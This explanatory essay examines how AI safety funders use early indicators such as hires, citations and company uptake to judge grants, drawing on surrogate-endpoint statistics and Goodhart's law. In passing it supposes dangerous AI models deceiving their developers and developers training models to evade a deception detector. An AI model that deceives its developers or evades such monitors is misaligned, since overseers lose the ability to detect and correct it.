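# Leading indicators as proxies for the delayed impact of research grants

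## Why funders judge research grants by early signs

A leading indicator is something a funder can observe soon after making a grant and use to judge an effect it expects much later. Economists use the term for figures such as new orders for machinery, which tend to change before the rest of the economy. Research funders rely on indicators because the benefits of research often arrive long after the grant ends. Judging a grant is especially hard when it is meant to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, because the funder is hoping that something will not happen and has to decide within a year or two whether to renew.

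Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the largest funders of technical AI safety research. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it made more than 200 grants for this research in 2025, totaling $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. Its staff have to decide on new grants before they can learn whether earlier ones made AI safer.

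### From a grant to its effect

A hypothetical funder gives $500,000 to a small group that works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model when it produces an answer. The group hopes to find a way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. Neither the sum nor the topic is unusual. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, issued in 2025, offered between $50,000 and $5 million for projects typically lasting six months to two years. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a science philanthropy, invited proposals on this problem and offered $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years.

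The funder expects its money to pay for researchers, who will write papers. An AI company will then adopt a method from the papers, making its models less likely to do great harm. The delays below are guesses for the invented case.

| Link | What the funder can observe | Time after payment |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The transfer and the budget | None |
| Hires | Names, contracts, earlier work | 2 to 6 months |
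| Papers | The texts and code, and later the citations | 9 to 24 months, longer for citations |
| Use by an AI company | Company reports, private word from its staff | 1 to 5 years, if ever |
| Lower risk | Nothing directly | Unknown |

Some research takes much longer than this. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in a footnote to its 2025 call that fundamental work in any field often takes many years or even decades to produce usable techniques.

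The papers, the code and the working team are outputs, things the project itself produces. An outcome is a resulting change in what other people do, such as the company's decision to adopt the method. Impact is the final effect on what the funder cares about, in this case the fall in risk. An output or an outcome can serve as a leading indicator if it comes early enough.

The grant deserves credit only for the difference it made, so judging it requires working out what would have happened without it. If another foundation would have given the same group $500,000 three months later, the grant only got the group its money three months sooner. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave this as a reason to hesitate over projects that suit another funder, since that funder either would soon have paid for them or had already declined for good reasons.

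Even when every step from grant to impact is visible, it can be unclear what would have happened without the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in late 2020, opens with a philanthropic success from 1991. As the Soviet Union collapsed, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on its nuclear weapons. The task force produced a report (the output), and Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar introduced a law to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals (the outcome). By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Nunn later described the report's effect on him as "astounding". But Ash Carter, who co-wrote the report, recalled in a later book that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. It is therefore unclear how much of the law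 to credit to the foundations, even with a senator's account of the report's influence and warheads that inspectors could count.

A funder can also make a staged grant, which it pays in parts, deciding on each part after seeing the results of the one before. It might pay the interpretability group $200,000 now and the other $300,000 after twelve months, provided that the group's detector by then catches more deceptive answers than a test that reads only the model's text. A result like this, agreed in advance and with a date, is called a milestone. Schmidt Sciences came close to offering staged grants when it called its programme a pilot and told applicants that "signs of meaningful progress" might lead to a much larger investment. But it did not tie that investment to a particular result or date.

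### Many failures, few hits

Even a funder willing to wait for final results gets very little feedback if it backs long shots. In 2016 Open Philanthropy described its approach as "hits-based", meaning that it would support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Hits are the few grants in a portfolio that produce most of its value. By Open Philanthropy's reckoning, a grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Suppose one grants officer picks projects with a 10% chance of success and a colleague picks projects with a 5% chance. After ten independent grants, the better officer still has a 35% chance of having no successes (0.9 to the tenth power), and the worse one has a 60% chance. Ten failures in a row are therefore weak evidence of which officer is better, and each failure may take a decade to confirm.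 Nothing outside the organisation corrects it either. Announcing its change of name from Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving (2025) observed that a company that makes no profit eventually runs out of money, while philanthropy has no comparable mechanism. Outsiders have also wanted to know how often such grants succeed, and *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 for a study of the question.

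A funder that tolerates failure still needs early signs. In *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the 2016 essay, Coefficient Giving says it will not require conventional proof, but it asks grantees for clear goals and "legible outputs". Its staff do not fund a project if they cannot tell what success would look like. They also forecast each grant's odds of success and track the forecasts.

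How much early signs help a funder depends on what it can check later. For lead poisoning, Coefficient Giving often decides on grants by intermediate measures such as the amount of lead in spices or paint, because blood levels across a population take time to respond. Those measures can later be checked against blood lead. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in Bangladeshi turmeric, the country's food safety authority took action, and a follow-up study found that blood lead had fallen by roughly 30%. A goal such as lowering the probability of catastrophic bioterrorism has no comparable measurement, so the organisation relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. AI risk presents the same problem. It remains an open question how much proxy validity the indicators have, meaning how well a grant's effect on an indicator predicts its effect on the final goal. Statisticians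 have worked out when an early measure can stand in for a late one, but the conditions are hard to meet.

### Four families of indicator

Funders of AI safety research mainly watch for people hired, papers published, academic citations, use of the research by leading AI companies, and citations in policy documents.

Hiring shows up first. It tells the funder that money has turned into people at work on the problem, and for a training programme the later jobs of its graduates do the same service. Coefficient Giving describes MATS, a fellowship for newcomers to AI safety research, partly in these terms: the programme reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in the field. The figure leaves out how good their work is and whether they would have got there anyway. MATS admits 4 to 7% of applicants, and people who survive that selection might have found safety jobs without it. A low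 count can mislead as well. When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the programme in 2019, for $250,000, MATS was a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. A funder counting heads that year would have seen little reason to go on. (A chief executive's letter naturally recalls the small beginnings that grew. How many others stayed small is a different matter.)

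A funder can read a grant's papers and use citations to see whether other researchers have noticed them, but neither shows whether anyone uses the work in practice. Academics may cite a method hundreds of times and refine it on small models while no company ever runs it on a product. Interpretability had a large literature by 2025, yet Open Philanthropy wrote in that year's call that real-world applications had been limited, and that researchers had found few cases where the methods beat those that treat the model as a black box. Citation counts may also undervalue work that shows an approach fails. Schmidt Sciences explicitly invited negative results, in which ordinary retraining of a model consistently outperforms the interpretability method. A funder would want to know of such a result even if few people cited it.

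Uptake is the use of a grantee's work by an outside body. Uptake by AI companies is the form closest to the risk, since they build the systems in question. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic said it had "experimented" with three kinds of interpretability method as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. A similar report about its own method would be about the best news the invented group could get during the grant. But a company can try a method without letting the result change what it releases. It might also have developed the same method in-house. A simpler test might have caught the same faults, which is why Schmidt Sciences wants tools that beat baselines with no access to the model's internals. And companies can use outside work without telling anyone, so a lack of public reports is only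 weak evidence that the work went unused.

Policy citations track a different path to impact, through governments, and can appear quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, cited system cards that AI companies had published only the year before, including those for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a citation doesn't show whether any official relied on the work or whether it changed a rule. Nor does it show that the work is good. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It lists research on them from AI companies, safety organisations and the UK's AI Security Institute, as well as work that the International AI Safety Report cites. None of the cited work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers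 intend, had gone through formal peer review, probably because the field moves so quickly. A funder counting policy citations would have scored some of this work as a success, even though a funder counting only peer-reviewed articles would have scored all of it at zero.

These families of signs overlap. One good paper can earn academic citations, a trial at a company and a mention in a government report, and a funder who adds them up counts the same work three times.

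### Goals that might do harm

All of this assumes that reaching the early goals leads to good outcomes. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020 that in AI governance it often had trouble naming intermediate goals that would clearly improve the long-run result if someone achieved them. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase the risk by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI development might bring growth and calmer politics, or it might leave too little time to work out safeguards. Open Philanthropy called this doubt about whether reaching a goal would help or harm "sign uncertainty."

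Its worked example compares two $1 million grants. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. The second has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, but a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. The risk of harm halves the second grant's expected value, even though the benefit is twice as likely as the harm.

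In this example, an indicator can favor the worse grant. Suppose that both grants aim to get a law passed, that the law has no effect unless it passes, and that the funder can see only whether it passed. The safer grant succeeds 40% of the time and the riskier one 60%, because its harmful laws also count as successes. The riskier grant therefore looks 50% better by this indicator, even though it is worth half as much as the safer one.

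Open Philanthropy responded by funding research into which goals are worth pursuing, work on the few goals it had come to believe in, training and advice for governments, and field-building. It kept no concrete list of approved goals because its expectations were still changing. Field-building only postpones the problem, because the people it brings in will one day have to choose a policy. Open Philanthropy met sign uncertainty less often in its technical grants, which makes the case for funding the interpretability group stronger. Some doubt remains because a better understanding of a model's internals could help a company build a more powerful model.

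### Learning, renewal and comparison

How good an indicator has to be depends on what the funder does with it. Learning about past grants is the least demanding use. A funder that wants to know why a project stalled can use rough signs, discuss them with the researchers and change its mind later. Schmidt Sciences asks its grantees for interim and final reports and meetings with programme officers, and describes the meetings as "not evaluative". That should make it easier for researchers to admit that something failed. But they also know that signs of progress may bring them much more money, so some may hold back the worst news until the funder has decided whether to provide it.

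Deciding whether to renew a grant requires a better indicator, because the funder now has to predict what this group will do with more money. It could drop a slow project that would have become a hit, or support a hopeless one for years. A sign that is informative on average may be a poor guide to the rare exceptions, which is where a hits-based funder expects most of its value. Grantees also have a reason to work on improving the sign itself, and under Goodhart's law a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once it becomes a target.

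Comparing grantees is harder still, because the indicator has to mean the same thing for each of them. A fellowship produces hires by design, a theory group may write one paper in two years, and a policy institute may appear in government reports without publishing in journals. A ranking based on any single count would mostly reflect the kind of work each grantee does. To compare them fairly, the funder would need to know how much impact a hire, a paper or a citation represents for each grantee, and how much of that impact would have happened without the grant.

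Evidence on whether funders can rely on early signs comes from statistical and economic theory, randomized trials, publication and policy records, and natural experiments, in which a rule or accident changed how researchers were funded. Evidence specific to AI safety comes from follow-ups of grants and fellowships, case reports of research that companies and governments adopted, and forecasts and surveys of people in the field.

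## Statistical theory of when an early sign can stand in for a late effect

Medical researchers faced this problem long before funders of AI safety did. A cancer trial may take many years to show whether patients live longer, while a scan can show within months whether their tumours have shrunk. Statisticians use the word "surrogate" for an early measure that stands in for a late one, and they have debated since the 1980s what makes a surrogate valid.

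### Prentice's condition

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the definition of a surrogate that most later work starts from. A valid test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the late result. This is stricter than the standard other researchers had used, which required only that the surrogate correlate well with the late result.

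To turn this into a condition on data, write W for the treatment (1 for patients who receive it, 0 for the rest), S for the surrogate and Y for the late result. The condition is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

Prentice's condition is that once a statistician knows a patient's surrogate value, also knowing the patient's treatment does not improve the prediction of the late result. He wrote this for the death rate at each moment of a trial, given the surrogate's history up to then. He also required the surrogate to help predict the late result, and he excluded treatments whose effects on the surrogate cancel out in the average risk.

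Suppose the indicator for the hypothetical interpretability group is adoption by an AI company. Among methods that companies adopt, those the grant paid for must then reduce risk exactly as much as those it didn't. The same must hold among methods that no company adopts. A grant would violate this condition if no company adopted its method but one of its junior researchers learned enough to do important work five years later.

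Prentice's example shows how hard the condition is to meet. Some of his colleagues hoped to judge breast cancer screening by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside it run almost no risk of dying of the disease, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women face the same risk after such a diagnosis. A funder defining adoption faces a similar trade-off. Counting every trial run at a company mixes serious use with idle curiosity, in proportions that a grant may change, but counting only methods that alter a company's release decisions leaves out a lot of useful work.

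Whether the condition holds also depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice thought that blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in comparisons of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in comparisons of drugs that lower cholesterol. By the same reasoning, a funder with good evidence that papers track the value of theory groups has learned little about whether they track the value of fellowships.

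He ended "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea. In one large heart disease trial, the intervention had improved blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but the expected difference in deaths had not appeared. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a later review of methods, describes his standard as very high and probably unrealistic. Most indicators that funders use would surely fail it if anyone could run the test, so in practice it matters how they fail and how badly.

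### Where correlation misleads

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first changes the second. The four structures below can all produce a strong correlation between adoption and lower risk.

| Structure | Arrows | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prentice's condition holds | Grant → adoption → lower risk | Adoption captures the whole effect |
| A path bypasses the indicator | The same, plus an arrow from the grant straight to risk | Adoption misses part of the effect |
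| A common cause | The same as the top row, plus talent → adoption and talent → lower risk | The funder mistakes the effect of talent for the effect of adoption |
| The grant changes what adoption means | Grant → adoption, while the grant also alters the link from adoption to risk | Experience with earlier adopted work no longer applies |

A bypass can help or harm. Prentice's example was a cancer drug that shrinks tumours but has toxic effects that can kill. Similarly, a safety grant might produce a detector that a company adopts, while other developers learn from the published paper how to train models that evade it. The trained researcher in the earlier example is a beneficial bypass, so adoption understates the grant's value. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* includes the extreme case among its diagrams for cancer trials: a treatment affects both the surrogate and survival, but the two effects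 are unrelated.

Common causes of the indicator and the late result are harder to notice, because they can make the prediction wrong even when the grant's entire effect runs through the indicator. Chen (2026) gives an example in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*. Let T be 1 for a team with a grant and 0 for a team without, and let U be the team's talent, which the funder can't measure. The indicator is S = T + U and the late result is Y = S + U. Among teams without grants, S equals U, so Y = 2S, and each extra point on the indicator goes with two points of benefit. A grant adds one point to the indicator, so a funder relying on past teams would expect two points of benefit. But substituting for S gives Y = T + 2U, so the grant adds only one. The prediction is twice the true effect because high scores in the past partly reflected talent, which a grant doesn't change.

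David McKenzie, a World Bank economist, described a similar problem in *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, published in Development Impact. Some young women in Jordan will work whatever happens, some never will, and some work only while a wage subsidy lasts. Records show that women with jobs at 23 usually have jobs at 30. The subsidy raises employment at 23 but not at 30, because the women it moves into work stop when it ends. The pattern in the records comes from the other two groups, so using it to predict the subsidy's effect would wrongly suggest a lasting gain. The same problem could arise with research grants if a team publishes only because it has a grant, and its future is predicted from the later careers of teams that would have published anyway.

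Technology companies have the same difficulty with their own users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Participants broadly expected bias whenever a platform uses ordinary user records to estimate how early activity relates to later activity, because people with plenty of free time are more active in both periods.

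A treatment can also change how the indicator relates to the later outcome. If most advertisements are informative, people who click on them are more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement raises clicks without making anyone want the product, so the old relation between clicks and purchases no longer holds. The relation between adoption and later impact could fail in the same way if a grant led a team to build whatever companies find easiest to install.

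### The surrogate index

The clickbait example comes from *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025), which turns Prentice's condition into a way of estimating late effects. The method uses two samples and combines several early measures into one prediction.

The experimental sample is recent. It records who received the treatment and their early results, but the late results are not yet available. The observational sample is older and covers other people. It includes both early and late results but does not record who received the treatment. For a research funder, the experimental sample would be recent applicants, some with grants and some without, and the observational sample would be research teams from fifteen years ago whose late results are now known.

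The calculation has three steps.

1. In the older sample, estimate the average late result for each combination of early results: μ(s) = E[Y | S = s]. This function is the surrogate index.
2. Apply it to everyone in the recent sample, so that each person has a predicted late result.
3. Subtract the average prediction for people without the treatment from the average for people with it.

If the prediction is a weighted sum, the estimated late effect is the sum of the early effects, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose that in the older sample each extra paper is associated with 0.5 units of benefit, holding adoption constant, and each adoption with 6 units, holding the number of papers constant. A grant that adds two papers and raises the chance of adoption by 0.3 then has a predicted effect of 2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.8 units. The weights also avoid double counting where the signs overlap.

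To see why the method can work, start with the average late result of people who received the treatment and rewrite it:

- E[Y | W = 1] = E[ E[Y | S, W = 1] | W = 1 ]. This is always true: it averages within each value of S and then across values.
- = E[ E[Y | S] | W = 1 ]. This step uses Prentice's condition to drop the treatment from the inner average.
- = E[ μ(S) | W = 1 ]. This step replaces the unknown relation in the recent sample with the one from the older sample.

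The same steps apply to people without the treatment. The last step requires what Athey and colleagues call comparability, which means that people with the same early results must have the same distribution of late results in both samples. They point out that earlier work on surrogates relied on this assumption without stating it. The assumption is hard to satisfy in a fast-moving field. A method that a company adopted in 2016 went into far weaker systems than those of 2026, so the value of adoption then may be a poor guide to its value now.

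Another assumption, unconfoundedness, is that chance decides who gets the treatment, at least among people with the same background. A randomized trial guarantees this, but funders choose the applicants they expect to do best. They therefore may not know a grant's effect on the indicator, let alone its late effect.

Athey and colleagues also worked out how wrong the index is when an assumption fails. Leaving out background characteristics, let ρ be the share of people in the recent sample who received the treatment, and ρ(S) the same share among people with a given value of S. If Prentice's condition fails, the true effect minus the estimate is

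E[ {μ₁(S) − μ₀(S)} × ρ(S)(1 − ρ(S)) ] / ρ(1 − ρ),

where μ₁(S) and μ₀(S) are the average late results with and without the treatment at the same value of S. The error is small if the treatment makes little difference once S is fixed. If comparability fails instead, the error is

E[ {μ_E(S) − μ_O(S)} × (ρ(S) − ρ) ] / ρ(1 − ρ),

where μ_E and μ_O are the average late results in the recent and older samples. When the treatment hardly changes the early results, ρ(S) stays close to ρ and this error nearly vanishes. The grants most exposed to it are therefore the ones that move the indicator a lot, which are the ones a funder is most likely to celebrate.

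A funder cannot test these assumptions unless some sample contains the treatment, the early results and the late results together. Without Prentice's condition, if the late result can take any value, the data are compatible with an effect of any size. A yes-or-no late result limits the possible effects, but the range can still be wide. Athey and colleagues applied the method to a Californian job-training programme, where six quarters of data gave estimates close to the nine-year results. If they had not assumed Prentice's condition, the same data would have been compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in the employment rate to a 12.4-point rise.

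*Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Chen and Ritzwoller, 2022) compares the index with a related method for cases where the older sample also shows who received the treatment. A researcher can then estimate the relation between early and late results separately for the treated and untreated groups, so the method still works if the treatment affects the late result other than through the early one. It requires other assumptions, but this is a good reason for funders to keep track of rejected applicants as well as grantees.

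Even when all the data are available, a test can miss a damaging failure of the surrogate. In simulations where part of the treatment's effect bypassed the surrogate, Chen (2026) found a range of failures large enough to make the index's margins of error unreliable but too small for a standard check to detect in most datasets. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 shifted this range towards smaller failures but did not eliminate it, and every AI safety funder has far fewer than 10,000 grants.

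Some statisticians think Prentice's condition itself is the problem. Colin Begg and Denis Leung argued this in *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* (2000). Earlier researchers had calculated that, under the condition, a breast cancer trial that used predictors of death would yield nearly three times as much information about the effect on mortality as a trial that recorded the deaths. Begg and Leung accepted the calculation but rejected the strategy behind it. It is odd that a trial could provide more information about deaths without observing them, and the extra precision comes from assuming that the condition holds. Similarly, a funder who treats adoption as equivalent to impact will feel more certain because of that assumption.

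### When the index has the wrong sign

Suppose past work turned out to be worth 10 units if an AI company adopted it and 2 units if not. A new grant raises a team's chance of adoption from 0.2 to 0.5. The index value of the team's work is then 3.6 without the grant (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2) and 6.0 with it (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2), a gain of 2.4.

But suppose the team raises its chances of adoption by dropping the hard part of the problem and building something a company can install in an afternoon. This work is worth only 4 if a company adopts it and still 2 if none does. The expected value with the grant is then 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.0. The true effect is 3.0 − 3.6 = −0.6, so the grant did harm even though the index rose.

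The funder would see nothing wrong, because adoption went up and adopted work is still worth twice as much as the rest. The grant would do good only if adopted work were worth more than 5.2 units, so adopted work could lose almost half its old value before the effect turned negative. If half the teams in the recent sample have grants and the older sample resembles teams without them, then by the error formulas, 1.7 of the missing 3.0 units come from the failure of Prentice's condition and 1.3 from the failure of comparability.

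Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment has a negative effect on the late result even though it has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the late result. They showed that this could happen even with surrogates that met several of the formal definitions then in use. Tyler VanderWeele reached the related conclusion in 2013 that a positive association between surrogate and late result does not in general guarantee that the treatment affects both in the same direction.

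Statisticians have since looked for conditions that rule out the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives one set of three conditions, taken from earlier work by Parast and others. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better late results, the treatment must not lower the surrogate, and treated people must do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value. The invented grant meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because adopted work is worth 4 with the grant and 10 without. The third is also the one a funder can't check until late results come in.

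Such reversals are apparently uncommon on online platforms. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues report did not see them as a common concern, and thought the published literature exaggerates them because they make interesting papers. The exceptions cluster in a few areas, including content quality. When Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. Research grants may be closer to this exception than to the typical website change, since quality is what a funder most wants and finds hardest to count.

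Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, offer a cautious way to act under this doubt. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so even a perfect trial can't establish how one person's gain on the surrogate relates to that person's gain on the late result. They therefore consider a wide range of relations that fit the data and choose the weight on the surrogate that does best in the worst case. The weight can always be zero, which means ignoring the surrogate, and it shrinks towards zero if the data are compatible with gains on the surrogate going along with losses on the late result. Because the method is this cautious, it will sometimes discard a good surrogate. A funder that ignores the indicator must still decide about renewal on some other basis, usually the judgement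 of its staff.

### Indicators as evidence about a single grant

A funder deciding on a renewal may only need to know whether the project is likely to be a hit, which is a simpler question than what the grant causes. For that purpose, an indicator only has to appear more often among hits than among other projects. It doesn't have to capture the effect of the money, and talent that affects both the indicator and the result helps the prediction.

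Suppose that 5% of grants are hits and that an early sign, such as an AI company asking for the team's code, appears in 60% of hits and 20% of other grants. Out of 1,000 grants, the funder would expect 50 hits, 30 of them with the sign, and 950 other grants, 190 of them with the sign.

| | Sign | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Other grants | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

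Seeing the sign raises the chance of a hit from 5% to 30/220, or about 14%, and not seeing it lowers the chance to 20/780, or about 2.6%. About six out of seven grants with the sign are still not hits, and a funder who drops every grant without the sign loses 20 of the 50 hits, or 40%.

Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what a hit is worth compared with the cost of a renewal. If a hit has value only when the funder renews the grant, renewing the grants that show the sign is worthwhile once a hit is worth more than about 7 times the cost of a renewal (220/30). For grants without the sign, the threshold is 39 times (780/20). Between these values, the funder should renew only the grants that show the sign. Above 39, a funder with enough money should renew everything. A hits-based funder may well believe that its hits are worth hundreds of times what they cost, in which case it should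 end very few grants because of this indicator. The indicator is more useful when money is short. With a budget for 220 renewals, choosing by the sign keeps 30 hits, compared with about 11 when choosing at random.

The result is sensitive to how often ordinary projects show the sign. If 40% of them show it instead of 20%, the chance of a hit after seeing the sign is only about 7%. Additional signs help to the extent that they are independent. At the original frequencies, seeing two signs that occur independently among hits and among ordinary projects would raise the chance of a hit to 32%. If the second sign appears only because of the first, as when a government report cites a method because a company uses it, the chance stays at 14%.

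A funder could estimate all of these frequencies from past cases if a hit means a widely used method, but it has no cases to count if a hit means a real reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

### The sample that AI risk lacks

The surrogate index needs an older sample in which someone has recorded both the early signs and the late result. No such sample exists for AI catastrophe, and waiting won't readily produce one. The catastrophe that funders want to prevent has not occurred, so the late result is the same for every past project. A regression on an outcome that never varies gives every indicator a weight of zero. Funders are also trying to change a probability, which nobody observes directly, even in hindsight. A decade without disaster would be expected if the risk had been 1%, and would not be very surprising if it had been 20%. All the grants also act on the same world, so there is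 no separate late result for each grant.

At the opposite extreme, online platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Even so, participants agreed that learning good surrogates from experiments typically takes a large and representative set of long-run experiments, which few platforms have. Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a public library of indices, each checked against long-term results in a particular field. For AI risk, no index in such a library could be checked against the final outcome.

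A funder could use a sample from another field that has records of accidents and near misses, such as aviation safety or nuclear security. But it would have to assume that an airline's adoption of a safety method relates to later crashes in much the same way as an AI company's adoption of one relates to catastrophe, and it could not check that assumption.

So the last link rests on argument. A funder who claims that a deception detector reduces the risk has to argue that dangerous models would try to deceive their developers, that the detector would work on those models and not only on the ones in the experiments, and that a company would act on the alarm when delay would hurt its interests. Critics can challenge each step. Medicine also depends on such arguments. Prentice thought that data alone would typically not establish a surrogate, and that researchers would also need an account of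 the biological mechanism. But medical researchers can eventually count deaths, and some mechanisms that persuaded them turned out to be wrong. Arguments about AI risk have not been tested against outcomes in this way.

### Checking indicators against later links

A defender of indicators can reply that funders can measure every step between a grant and its impact except the last. Athey and colleagues suggest a similar approach, which is to test whether the index predicts a result held back from the middle of the period. A funder could test how well the hires and papers from its 2021 grants predict use by AI companies by 2026. A funder as large as Coefficient Giving makes enough grants to learn within a few years whether an indicator is strongly related to uptake or hardly related at all.

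This reply is sound up to a point. If early hires do not predict papers or uptake, they are a weak basis for renewal unless the funder can name another way they matter. The check can also reveal that a measure's meaning has changed. In the invented example, a panel of engineers who examined the adopted work would have noticed that it was worth less than before.

However, success at the early links is weaker evidence than it seems, because a correlation at each link does not guarantee one across the whole chain. Suppose that hires have a correlation of 0.7 with uptake, and uptake has a correlation of 0.7 with lower risk. If hires affect risk only through uptake and no common cause interferes, the correlation between hires and lower risk is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 in a simple linear model. Without those assumptions, it could lie anywhere from −0.02 to 1. With two correlations of 0.5, the range is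 −0.5 to 1. The correlation between hires and lower risk is guaranteed to be positive only if the squares of the two positive correlations add up to more than 1. Few measures in the study of research come close to that, and nobody can measure the correlation between uptake and lower risk in this case.

A funder has less left to argue if it tests its indicator against an outcome later in the causal chain. If it can show only that the indicator predicts uptake, it still has to argue that uptake makes models safer. If it can show that the indicator predicts a fall in the number of deceptive models that companies release, it has to argue only that fewer deceptive models would lower the chance of catastrophe. But that evidence takes longer to collect, and by then the companies will be building different models, which brings back the problem of comparability.

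## Economic theory of how grantees respond to indicators and milestones

In the worked portfolio, an AI company asks for the team's code in 60% of hits and 20% of other grants, regardless of how the funder uses that information. Once teams learn that a request leads to renewal, some will ask a friend at the company to make one. Requests then become more common among grants that aren't hits, so the assumed frequencies no longer hold. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in employees, borrowers and start-ups. Much of what they found carries over to research grants, but some of it depends on assumptions that grants don't meet.

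### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such failures: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial mechanism requires grantees to know or guess what the funder is watching.

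Regressional Goodhart occurs because high scores partly reflect luck. Suppose that half of the variation in citations between groups reflects the quality of their work and the other half is chance. The work of groups that score 10 points above the mean will then be, on average, only 5 points better than the mean. A funder that renews the most-cited groups will still get better groups than by choosing at random, but they will tend to be worse than their citations suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to correct, because the funder can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to discount a high score.

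Discounting works less well if luck can be extreme. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors do little harm. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores go with less of the goal among the top scores. In a field of 1,000 papers, for example, 900 might be ordinary, with about 20 citations each, and 100 good, with about 100 each. If public quarrels then lift ten papers at random to 2,000 citations, on average only one of the top ten will be good, while the next ten will all be good. This is somewhat less worrying for a hits-based funder because impact has extreme values too, but nobody knows whether impact or fame has the thicker tail in AI safety.

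Extremal Goodhart occurs when a funder selects so strongly on an indicator that it leaves the range in which it learned what the indicator means. Among groups that publish between one and six papers a year, those with more papers may well do better work. But a funder that seeks the highest count will find a group with thirty, whose members probably split each result into several papers or put their names on every paper from their department. They may have done so for years, and not in response to this funder. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolating beyond the data, and argues that it is harder to anticipate than the effect of luck because behaviour changes sharply at the extremes.

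In causal Goodhart, the funder's own action breaks the link between the indicator and impact. Suppose company engineers seek out teams with good methods, so the teams whose methods companies adopt also meet engineers often. The funder notices the pattern and pays for a liaison officer in every team. The teams then hold more meetings with engineers, but their methods are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many that they alter the wind.

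Adversarial Goodhart covers what people usually call gaming. If a funder judges a fellowship by how many alumni get jobs, the fellowship can admit applicants who already have offers. Sometimes a reward leads people to create more of the problem it was meant to reduce. In one story, possibly a legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people started to breed them. A funder that pays a team for each safety flaw it reports might get a similar result if the team can train the flawed models itself.

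### Work that no indicator captures

Grantees can respond harmfully to an indicator without deceiving anyone. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills that tests cover, and argued that a fixed wage would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom use their model to work out the conditions under which the opponents are right.

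An agent divides effort between two tasks, only one of which can be measured. How burdensome the agent finds the work depends only on the total effort. People don't mind a certain amount of work, so an agent on a fixed wage still does some and is willing to divide it as the employer asks. The employer gets nothing of value if the agent completely neglects the unmeasured task.

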